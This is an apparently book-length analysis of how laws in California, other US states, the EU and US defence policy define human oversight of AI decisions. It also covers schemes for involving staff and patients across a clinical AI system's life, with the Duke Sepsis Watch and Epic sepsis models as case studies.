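A hospital can plant errors to find out whether its doctors' approval catches anything, but laws on human oversight rarely require such a test. They regulate the decision itself, and small differences in wording matter a great deal. Suppose an insurer's software works through a night's requests for treatment and recommends refusing 400 of them. A doctor arrives in the morning to deal with the list. A law could demand any of the following:

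- Presence: a person takes part before the refusals go out. The doctor could select all 400 and click "approve".
- Review: a person examines each case. The doctor has to open the files.
- Independent judgement: a person reaches her own conclusion. The doctor has to work out what she thinks, and can't just check that the software's reasons look sensible.
- Conditions for judgement: the employer makes independent judgement possible. The insurer has to give the doctor time, information and the freedom to disagree.

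A law about conditions regulates the employer's conduct rather than the doctor's, so the insurer could comply fully while the doctor still clicked "approve" 400 times.

### Health insurers and the batch of refusals

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, a process called utilisation review. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has regulated the use of AI in these reviews since January 2025. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) explains that a licensed professional must make an individual determination for each member of a health plan. Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* adds that this person must be competent to evaluate the clinical issues. Under the statute, the professional must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's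 recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

Several states followed in 2026. The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) took effect in July. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026), the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 319* and the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) are due to apply from 1 January 2027. All four allow insurers to use AI but differ in what a person must do before a refusal.

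| Law | Operative words | Would approving 400 unread refusals satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | "by reviewing and considering" the individual case | No |
| Utah SB 319 | "independent medical judgment" | No |
| Colorado HB26-1139 | "human review and approval of the denial" | Probably not, but "review" has no definition |
| Iowa HF 2635 | AI may not be the "sole basis" | Probably not, but one small extra reason might be enough |
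| Georgia SB 444 | a review "in which a clinical peer participates" | Possibly |

These answers follow from the bare wording, and a court or regulator may interpret it differently.

Georgia's law is the most permissive. The software may issue a refusal only after a person conducts a review involving a clinical peer, meaning a suitable fellow clinician. The law doesn't specify what the peer has to read or decide. It forbids AI to "supersede the judgment" of the peer, but this has no effect if the peer clicks through a list without making a judgement. An earlier draft would have stopped insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a refusal. The legislature replaced that rule with the required review, but the final act's title still describes decisions that "shall not be based solely on" AI, which a judge could use to support a stricter reading.

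Iowa kept the "sole basis" wording, which covers decisions to refuse, delay or downgrade a request, such as by treating an urgent request as routine. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) notes that the insurer's reviewers must also confirm in writing that the person who reviewed the case was qualified. This confirmation goes to the provider who made the request, not to the patient, and includes little about what the reviewer did.

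Colorado requires a competent professional to review and approve "the denial", in the singular, so approving denials for 400 patients with one click looks like a breach. But Colorado requires the software to consider the patient's history, whereas California requires the professional to do so. A reviewer who glanced at each recommendation for ten seconds would therefore have a better defence in Colorado than in California. Colorado does make such practices easier to discover, because insurers must keep audit logs and tell the state how their human oversight works.

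Utah's wording is the most demanding because the reviewer must not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source", which covers software and presumably a colleague's opinion. The rule is hard to enforce because a doctor who carefully reads 400 files and agrees with every recommendation leaves the same list of approvals as one who approves every recommendation without reading any. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to look at how long each case took.

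Washington, which also passed a law in 2026, follows California in listing what the reviewer must consider. According to the National Law Review, insurers there must also report the percentage of refusals that AI assisted. A bill before the Louisiana Legislature was even clearer, requiring the physician who signs a refusal to have "personally reviewed the medical record". That wording would rule out the batch approval without any argument about what counts as a review.

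Insurers can still automate many approvals. Colorado explicitly permits AI for "expedited approvals", and Iowa allows it to do the first review. Requiring a person only for refusals makes more sense here than in the housing office, because approving one patient's operation doesn't directly take one away from someone else.

### California's AB 1979 and the clause it lost

Insurance laws govern whether somebody pays for treatment. California's AB 1979 governs the treatment itself. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main requirement became much weaker on the way:

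| Version | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 19 March | No AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement |
| 9 April | No AI to "replace the use of professional judgment" |
| 23 April | No clinical decision based solely on the software's output, and a professional who "exercises independent professional judgment" when approving one |
| 2 July and final | "Reasonable steps" to ensure that a professional "retains the ability to exercise" such judgement |

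The March version of the bill, described by the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026), would have barred AI from most of medicine. The April ban on replacing judgement was narrower, but doctors and hospitals still objected. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) quotes the state's medical association as arguing that the bill would prevent the use of AI to assess patients and write clinical notes, even under a doctor's direct supervision. The committee therefore proposed the two duties in the 23 April version, which the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) sets out.

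The California Hospital Association also objected to those duties, saying the bill made hospitals responsible for something only the individual clinician can do. Hospitals would have had to prove that clinicians weren't relying solely on software that sorts and presents patient records.

CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), which tracks the bill's successive versions, shows that legislators first changed "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise". A later amendment deleted the rule against decisions based solely on the software and softened the remaining duty from ensuring an outcome to taking "reasonable steps" to ensure it. The hospital association ended up neutral, according to its *Bill Tracker*.

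The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), therefore mostly regulates the conditions for judgement. A hospital doesn't breach this duty if a doctor could have disagreed with the software but never thought about it. The law also requires some human involvement, because a hospital or clinic may not let AI "independently perform" a clinical function that legally requires a licence, or use AI to direct unlicensed staff in such a function. The law exempts appointment reminders and similar messages.

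Lawyers can miss the change between the April draft of AB 1979 and the signed law. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes AB 1979 as requiring steps to ensure that a provider "exercises independent clinical judgment", under a heading that says the clinician makes the final call. That is close to the April draft, whereas the signed law protects the clinician's ability to make that call.

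The hospitals' complaint about the April draft was partly right, because a hospital can't make a doctor think. But it does control her caseload, what she sees on the screen and what happens to her if she disagrees, so a duty covering these conditions is fair. However, "reasonable steps" sets no minimum. If a hospital gives a doctor 96 seconds for each case, she arguably can't exercise independent judgement on all of them, and a regulator could treat that as a violation, though nobody knows yet whether one will.

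California's AB 2575, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have banned employers from punishing staff for overriding clinical software or for relying on it. It would also have stopped those who develop, choose or deploy such software from escaping liability by blaming a clinician for not overriding it. That would have dealt directly with the moral crumple zone. According to Holland & Knight, Newsom's reasons were that it would be impractical to establish that a punishment was based "solely" on the clinician's choice, and that the state's labour commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

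The first reason has some force. An employer who dislikes an override can usually find something else to complain about. A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) had the opposite worry, that an early version of the bill would excuse workers from all professional accountability. Legislators then amended it to preserve the duty to meet the normal standard of care. Without AB 2575, a doctor penalised for an override could try to argue that her hospital had failed to protect her ability to judge, but AB 1979 gives her no complaints procedure of her own.

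From January 2027, a companion law, SB 503, requires developers to give healthcare providers a statement of a system's intended uses and foreseeable risks, with documentation on its training data and performance.

### Dismissal by software

SB 947, which Newsom signed at the same time, covers employers' use of automated decision systems and takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Holland & Knight, an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as personnel files, a supervisor's assessment or examples of the employee's work. The law also bans employers from using these systems to infer a protected characteristic or to retaliate against employees for exercising their rights.

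This is a fairly concrete requirement of review because it names the kind of evidence a person needs. Suppose a warehouse's software flags 40 packers for dismissal as too slow. The manager can't approve any of the dismissals without evidence about that packer beyond the software's output. When she looks for it, she may discover that one of them was training new staff that month.

But a manager who has to corroborate a dismissal may look only for evidence that supports it, and forty personnel files will probably contain a few late arrivals. That evidence may also depend on the software, for instance if a supervisor wrote her assessment after seeing the same speed scores. The rule would protect the packers better if managers also had to look for evidence in their favour and let them reply before the decision.

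### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's main rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems, a status that usually depends on their intended purpose. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
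- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Like AB 1979, Article 14 regulates the conditions for human judgement. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a provider's system can comply even if a person only monitors it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the articles cover most of what a reviewer needs. They don't mention time, although "support" could include it, and they don't address the reviewer's motive.

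The reference to automation bias is unusual for a statute and shows that the legislators understood the problem. But awareness of the bias does little to prevent it, since planted errors misled the Pakistani doctors despite their training on AI. A provider may satisfy the duty by putting a warning on the screen, even if the warning doesn't change how anyone uses the system.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. A police force could therefore be exempt in the kind of situation that led to the wrongful arrest in Detroit.

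These duties do not yet bind deployers of high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The housing office's ranking would fall under the 2027 date if it decides who gets public assistance. Until the duties apply, people affected by these systems have to rely on older law.

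### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The most important older law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

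The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could avoid the ban by having an employee click "approve". Europe's data protection authorities tried to close it in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018). On their reading, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so the law requires something closer to review than mere presence.

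In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held, it disclosed the score and a general outline of its method but kept the details secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

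If the Court had accepted this, the applicant would have had little protection from either company. The lender could point to the employee who made the decision, and SCHUFA could point to the lender. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA then needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 to produce the score.

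The test in this ruling is how people actually use a system, even if a person signs off on the decision. By analogy, a company that sold rankings to the housing office might be making the decision itself if caseworkers almost always followed them. The Court didn't say how much influence is too much, and it didn't make accuracy part of the test. Article 22 can apply whether lenders follow a score because nobody has time to question it or because it predicts default very well. Leaving accuracy out makes sense if people have a right to a human decision, but less sense if the only aim is to reduce mistakes.

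### Weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The AI Act excludes military systems. In the United States, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense last revised in January 2023. It requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected.

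The directive neither requires a human in the loop nor bans autonomous weapons. Senior officials have to approve most of them before development and again before use, though there are exemptions, such as for supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden attack. In a paper for UN talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that judgement doesn't require manual control of the weapon. An officer who switches on a ship's missile defences in a chosen area, knowing how they behave, may have exercised enough judgement even if nobody approves each shot.

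This rule, too, is about the conditions for judgement. Campaigners want a stronger one, which they usually call "meaningful human control". António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon also revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, without publishing it. According to a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In Baum and Laux's terms, the person would change from a gate to a switch. The doctrine also states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

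Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine's new chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But the statement depends on which decisions count as critical, and it isn't a promise about later systems.

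If an enemy missile arrives in seconds, a defence that waits for human approval may be useless. A similar argument about speed supports Auto GCAS in fighter jets. The comparison is weaker for attacks. Auto GCAS takes over to save the pilot, but a targeting system can kill people who have no connection with the operator, and it can be hard to establish even afterwards whether someone was a lawful target. Many attacks also leave time for a person to decide.

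The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It also accepts that AI-assisted decisions raise "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that need clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide those guidelines. Commanders remain responsible for what they attack and for obeying the law of war, so they could be held accountable for an attack that a machine began. Some targeting experts see a different use for AI in checking people's work. For example, software could compare a proposed target with public maps and prompt a person to look again if something doesn't match.

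Anthropic, an AI developer whose models the Pentagon uses on classified networks, fell out with it after insisting that the technology isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

A presidential memorandum has since given the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan was still calling for an update and described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. No replacement for the 2023 directive seems to be public yet, so "appropriate levels of human judgment" remains the published standard, though it could soon change.

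### Design input in these rules

Nearly all of these rules concern final authority. The state insurance laws give patients no influence over the software that assesses their requests, although Utah's insurers will have to explain publicly how they use AI. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, so people who work with clinical software helped shape the law. The law doesn't give them a say in which software their hospital buys or how it works. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to have controls that trained operators can readily understand, but it doesn't entitle operators to take part in the design.

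European law goes a little further. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it starts any high-risk processing of personal data, and to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". The housing office would have to consider asking applicants about its ranking before using it. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a right to design input, but the office can decide that asking isn't appropriate, and it doesn't have to follow the answers.

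Under the AI Act, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This requirement does not give workers a say, and the Norwegian and Swedish unions of the 1970s wanted considerably more than to be informed. The Act also encourages codes of conduct that promote stakeholder participation in design, but developers do not have to follow them.

### Protection or signatures

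Supporters of these laws object to patients being refused care without a human considering their case. Senator Lisa Cutter, a sponsor of Colorado's law, said that AI was already denying people life-saving care without human oversight. EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare* (2026) carries her statement but gives no figures. Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1120, argued in a California State Senate release that an algorithm doesn't fully know a patient's medical history and can make erroneous or biased decisions.

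A legal requirement for a human decision can help such patients even if reviewers are far from perfect. It makes mass refusal more expensive, because a licensed reviewer has to spend time on each case, and that reviewer has something to lose by signing a refusal that makes no medical sense. The patient's doctor can argue with the reviewer, and a court can question them. An insurer that ignored a "review and approval" requirement would be breaking the law even if its software were accurate, so the patient wouldn't have to prove that the algorithm was faulty.

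Green objects that such rules can make a poor system look acceptable. Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, accepted part of this objection. In a statement that the Medical Board of California quotes, she said that a human in the loop "is not a panacea" and cited a study in which clinicians became less accurate with help from a biased model. Her final bill still depends on clinicians' judgement. None of the American healthcare laws described here sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time for each case, or requires the deployer to show that its reviewers catch errors. An insurer could therefore have one licensed doctor sign refusals all day while keeping complete records of her qualifications.

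The wording affects how easily that can happen. A law that requires only a person's presence makes it very easy. A law that lists what the reviewer must read makes unread approvals illegal, and time-stamped logs make them provable. A requirement of independent judgement sounds stronger, but without such records an inspector can rarely tell whether the reviewer complied. Rules about working conditions have the best chance of addressing the causes, since the employer controls the reviewer's time and authority, provided a regulator is willing to decide how little time is too little.

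There is hardly any evidence yet on which kind of rule works best. Most of the American laws are too new, and Article 14 doesn't bind anyone until the end of 2027. SB 1120 is old enough to study. California could compare how often patients won appeals against refusals before and after January 2025, and measure how long reviewers now spend on each case. If insurers' reviewers take a few seconds and appeals succeed as often as before, then the law has mainly added a signature to each refusal without improving the decisions.

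## Organising involvement from first proposal to retirement

Few of the laws described so far give nurses or patients a say in design, so a hospital has to organise their involvement itself. Several researchers have published schemes for this, but they disagree about how much people without technical training should take part while developers build the model.

### Shared decisions or an hourglass

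*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) divides a system's life into five phases: framing the problem, design, implementation, deployment and maintenance. In each phase, citizens, specialists in the field and technologists make the decisions together, and the affected community has a right of veto. Citizens also take part in the technical work, helping to choose data sources and types of model, then reviewing error reports while the developers train the system.

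The veto seems to weaken in the maintenance phase, when citizen assemblies or standing committees "may recommend" that the owner update, suspend or retire the system. If the owner refuses, a recommendation gives them much less power than a veto would. Mushkani and colleagues say each project has to decide how to settle disputes, but they don't propose a rule.

The scheme is based on a literature review and four three-hour workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. No lay citizens took part, so professionals alone designed the public's role. The participants thought the scheme was feasible on an ordinary budget if roles and incentives were clear from the start. Nobody has yet tested it on a real system.

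Jauhar and colleagues prefer an "hourglass", in which participation is broad at the start and end and narrow in the middle. They borrow the idea from political scientists who study how countries write constitutions. The public helps decide what kind of assembly should write the constitution, a closed assembly drafts it, and the public then debates the result. In an AI project, non-experts would help decide whether the problem needs a technical solution at all. Data scientists and engineers would then work mostly alone until the non-experts returned for the final stages.

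Jauhar and colleagues' main reason is the time a team would have to spend teaching patients about types of model before getting useful comments from them. But they make an exception for urgent information. If non-experts know something crucial about how the team is turning raw data into the facts a model uses, the team should hear it immediately, because many biases enter at that step. When several people want a say at a given stage, they think urgency should count most, then expertise, then power, though they expect powerful people to get their way regardless.

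At a consultation on a draft of the proposal, someone objected that all parties may be needed at every stage, since a team can't know in advance who has relevant information. Jauhar and colleagues accept that this has some merit, and reply that the hourglass is guidance that teams can depart from.

The exception for urgent information is weak in practice because a patient can't object to the use of her postcode if nobody has told her that the model uses it. But a veto over every decision in the middle would cover hundreds of choices that make no noticeable difference to patients. It would be better to sort the decisions by the knowledge they require. Patients can say whether a missed illness is worse than ten false alarms, but they don't need to choose between two types of neural network.

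### A plan for a hospital warning system

Suppose a hospital wants software that warns staff when a patient is developing a dangerous condition. It sets up a panel of four patients or relatives, three nurses and two doctors. The panel's powers could be as follows:

| Stage | Who takes part | What the panel decides | What it only advises on | Record | Who can stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
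| Proposal | Panel, managers, a data scientist with no stake in the project | Whether the need is real, and which findings would end the project | Budget, choice of supplier | Statement of the need and the alternatives | Panel or hospital board |
| Building | Developer and medical experts, with the panel at three fixed meetings | Which personal facts the model may not use, and which mistakes are worst | Type of model, medical definition of the condition | Log of data choices, with reasons in plain language | Panel or board |
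| Testing | Ward staff, panel, an independent tester | The pass mark, before anyone sees the results | Test methods | Results for each patient group, including failures | Tester, if the system misses the pass mark; panel or board |
| Deployment | Ward staff, panel, managers | Who receives a warning, and what patients are told | Training, staffing, start date | A named person for each task | Panel, chief nurse or medical director |
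| Use | Ward staff, safety officer, panel every three months | Whether to accept changes to the warnings or their use | Routine repairs | Log of warnings, responses, complaints and updates | Any senior clinician on duty can pause it; the board withdraws it |
| Retirement | Ward staff, panel, records staff | How to tell patients and staff | Storage of data, end of the contract | Reasons for withdrawal and final results | Medical director can delay withdrawal for 30 days if wards have no safe substitute |

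The three meetings during building are a compromise between the two published schemes. The engineers do the technical work, but they must bring a few choices to the panel in words it can understand. They must also keep a log that members can read between meetings, so that members can raise anything urgent.

The panel can block the system but can't force the hospital to use it. The board answers to courts and regulators for any harm, and it would be unfair to hold it responsible for a system it wanted to switch off. Mushkani and colleagues mention a possible conflict between community vetoes and an organisation's accountability, but don't examine it in practice. Limiting the panel to blocking reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it, since blocking useful software can also harm patients. The panel should therefore give its reasons in writing and vote again if new evidence appears. This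 arrangement falls short of ownership, because the board creates the panel and could dissolve it.

The panel sets the pass mark in advance, just as it does the findings that would end the project, so that a disappointing score is harder to excuse. Testing should include a period in which the software runs on current patients but nobody acts on its output. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, recommend such "shadowing" studies as one way to see how a model would fit into real work. Nurses would also learn from shadowing how many warnings to expect on a night shift.

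One senior clinician can pause the system because there is no time for a meeting in an emergency. The system should restart only after the safety officer and the panel's chair both agree that someone has found and fixed the problem.

### Checking whether people did their jobs

A hospital can fill in such a table and then ignore it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that an outsider check what each person did, which they call "assurance". They describe an audit as mostly judging a finished system's results, whereas assurance also covers the process that produced the system. It ideally takes place after each stage, while the organisation can still fix any problems.

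The outside reviewer first finds out who filled six roles: leader, designer, developer, deployer, end-user and member of an affected community. The reviewer then interviews these people about their responsibilities at the stages that concern them. The reviewer might ask a leader what would cause the organisation to shut the system down, and a deployer how they would know when to return to an earlier version. End-users say how they use the output and whether they helped design or try out the system. The reviewer also collects data, code and documents, then grades the process and the results on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

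Kim and colleagues tried the interviews on two real systems. They interviewed four people about a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned. They also interviewed seven people, including three end-users, about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing.

The interviews brought up serious problems. One person who worked on the tagging tool said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". A leader blamed pressure to show that the business was doing something with AI. At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know what effect the model had on people further down the line, but had no way to find out.

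In this test, Kim and colleagues tried out the method's interviews but not its assessment of results, because they didn't collect the systems' data, performance figures or documents. They also didn't interview anyone from an affected community, and a housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance heard a ten-minute presentation and were largely positive, but their opinions don't show that the method improves any system. The research had funding from a centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

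One of those experts could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside review. A hospital might accept one if its insurer or a regulator demanded it. Kim and colleagues suggest that a hospital that can afford only one review should hold it at the proposal stage, when mistakes are cheapest to correct and the people who made the decisions still remember their reasons.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

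Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch is a well-documented example of staff shaping how an AI system fits into their work. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment with fluids and antibiotics is associated with fewer deaths. The idea for the system came from clinicians at the hospital, where the need was clear. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that, by the hospital's definition, more than a fifth of adults admitted through its emergency department develop sepsis. Almost 68 per cent of sepsis cases arise within 24 hours of arrival, so the emergency department was a good place to start.

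The developers trained a model on 42,000 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would develop sepsis in the next four hours. At the same time, a team of clinicians, administrators and data scientists worked out what should happen after a warning, so staff could influence the procedure before the software was finished. As the study describes it, the team did not include patients.

Duke had already tried an automatic warning system for patients who were getting worse, but nurses ignored most of its alerts. For Sepsis Watch, the hospital therefore had nurses on its rapid response team, which normally goes to patients who suddenly deteriorate, monitor the screen. When the software rates a patient as high risk, one of these nurses reviews the case and phones the doctor in the emergency department, who decides whether to treat. In the terms used earlier, the doctor is a gate for treatment,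 and the nurse filters the warnings.

Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the system and found that the nurses did a good deal of unplanned work to make it function. A nurse had to phone a busy doctor she might not know and explain a warning that the software didn't explain. Nurses learned to check the patient's record first and to choose a good moment to call. They worked this out after the launch, so a design team that had disbanded on launch day wouldn't have heard about it.

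*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the launch. According to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, the system was available 99.34 per cent of the time during its six-month pilot, so it was down for about 29 hours in total. On an average day, 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and another 7 were at high risk. A manager can use these figures to see whether the software is running and how much work it creates, but not whether patients do better.

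The hospital also measured whether staff gave the recommended treatment in time. Before the launch, 62 per cent of patients received antibiotics within the three-hour target and 90 per cent had the recommended blood cultures taken. The review credits Sepsis Watch with improving these rates but gives no post-launch figures to support that claim.

Researchers have since tested the model at another American health system, Summa Health, using 205,005 visits to four emergency departments. The test is relevant to hospitals that might adopt the model, but a test on records can't show whether their nurses and doctors would respond as Duke's did.

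*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* provides better evidence on patients, from a different model. It compared care in two emergency departments before and after they introduced the model. Deaths from sepsis in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share of patients who received the full set of recommended treatments rose by 5 points. The researchers believed theirs was the first study to link live use of a deep learning sepsis model to better patient outcomes, though other changes in the departments could explain part of the improvement. Nurses reported passing on their concern to a doctor or other provider in only about 55 per cent of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. This fits the idea that a warning helps when someone acts on it, but nurses may also have spoken up more often about the sickest patients.

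### Epic's sepsis model

Epic sells the electronic record software that many American hospitals use, and hundreds of them have switched on the sepsis model within it. Unlike Duke, which designed its procedure around one emergency department, Epic built a product for hospitals with very different patients and routines.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between them. At the threshold they studied, the model raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays but caught only 33 per cent of the sepsis cases. In practice, for every 1,000 stays:

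- about 66 patients had sepsis;
- the model raised an alert for about 181 patients;
- about 22 of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

Staff would therefore have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and would still have had no warning about the other 44.

The performance of Epic's first sepsis model varied widely between hospitals. Researchers often measure the performance of such models by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of Epic's model, so it did slightly worse than guessing in at least one test.

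Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This looks like a considerable improvement, although the tests of the two versions used different hospitals and patients. The new version still raised many false alarms and varied a lot in performance between institutions. The researchers advised each hospital to test it locally, plan how staff should handle false alarms and find a way to silence unnecessary alerts.

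The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that Duke succeeded because it involved its staff and Epic failed because it didn't. The Michigan researchers measured how accurately Epic's model sorted patients, while the figures from Duke's pilot mostly show that the software ran and how many people it flagged. Duke also had data from its own hospital, its own definition of sepsis, and nurses assigned to act on the warnings. Any of these could matter more than staff involvement in the design. Epic's later results also suggest that a developer can improve a model considerably without each hospital's staff helping to design it.

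A health system could randomise the comparison suggested earlier by installing the same model in 20 emergency departments and letting staff in ten of them, chosen at random, redesign the response to a warning. If patients in those ten departments got antibiotics sooner than patients in the others, staff participation would be a plausible reason.

### How involvement breaks down

Involvement most often fails because it ends at launch. The project team moves on and nobody reads the complaints. In 2022, India introduced DigiYatra, a face recognition system for air passengers, at three airports, and people immediately reported faults on social media. Jauhar and colleagues found little public information on whether anyone used those reports to improve the system. Before launching a system, a hospital should schedule the panel's meetings for the first two years of use. It should pay for them from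 the same budget as the software.

Staff also need a way to report problems without risking their jobs. *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence* (Zowghi and da Rimini, 2023) recommends safe, anonymous channels for people inside and outside the organisation. It also recommends watching for changes in the setting where a system is used. A system trained in large city hospitals may work badly in a small rural one, where staff may have had different training and enter data differently. If a hospital group takes over a rural clinic, it should treat the clinic as a new site and test the software before using it there.

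Model updates can also leave a hospital with a system that nobody there has tested. Epic's second version may be much better than its first, but a nurse who has learned when to distrust the first will have to learn again. The hospital should rerun its local test cases on every new version. If the warnings stay the same, the safety officer can accept the update and inform the panel. If they change noticeably, or the supplier adds a new use, the update should go back to the testing stage. Mushkani and colleagues also want projects to plan how to renew people's consent when a system's functions change.

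People tire of meetings, change jobs or become ill. If each member of the nine-person panel has a one-in-four chance of leaving in any year, only about four of the original members will remain after three years. Project teams change too. The housing tool that Kim and colleagues examined had passed through three teams of developers, and one end-user's memories of the early stages felt "a little messy". Fixed two-year terms, with half the seats changing each year, would make departures predictable. New members should spend one meeting with the people they replace, and they need a record of past decisions and the reasons for them.

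Involvement also costs money. A participant in the Montréal workshops said that monthly meetings would be possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. The figures below are invented, but they give an idea of the scale for a panel that meets 12 times in its first year, with three hours of work for each meeting:

| Item | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|
| Four patients or relatives, at $40 an hour | $5,760 |
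| Their travel and childcare, at $50 a meeting each | $2,400 |
| Five staff members, at $70 an hour | $12,600 |
| A facilitator, at $500 a meeting | $6,000 |
| Total | $26,760 |

With four meetings a year after the launch, the panel's cost falls to about $8,900. By comparison, if a nurse spent five minutes acting on the warning for each of the 21 patients that Duke's system flagged on an average day, the work would take 639 hours a year and cost nearly $45,000 at the same hourly rate. A small clinic may be unable to afford either, and would do better to share a panel with other clinics that use the same software.

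### When staff and patients disagree

The number of warnings is a likely source of conflict. Suppose the patients on the panel want to lower the threshold so that the software flags 35 people a day instead of 21. The nurse who makes the calls would need another 70 minutes a day, at five minutes per call. The patients may think catching sepsis earlier is worth the extra time, while the nurses know that those 70 minutes have to come from other patients' care. Patients may also disagree among themselves, since a false alarm can lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

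Jauhar and colleagues describe two ways to turn such views into a decision. Voting gives a clear result, but someone has to frame the options and decide how much each vote counts. Jauhar and colleagues would give doctors' votes more weight than ethicists' on software that looks for cancer in scans. The other method is sorting, in which the project team groups people's comments and turns them into a list of actions. Sorting allows a freer discussion, but the team can discard a comment without anyone noticing.

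The hospital should first separate out the factual part of the dispute. The panel could ask for two weeks of shadow running at the lower threshold to measure how many more cases the software finds and how many more false alarms it raises. If the extra warnings identify no additional cases, the patients may well drop the proposal.

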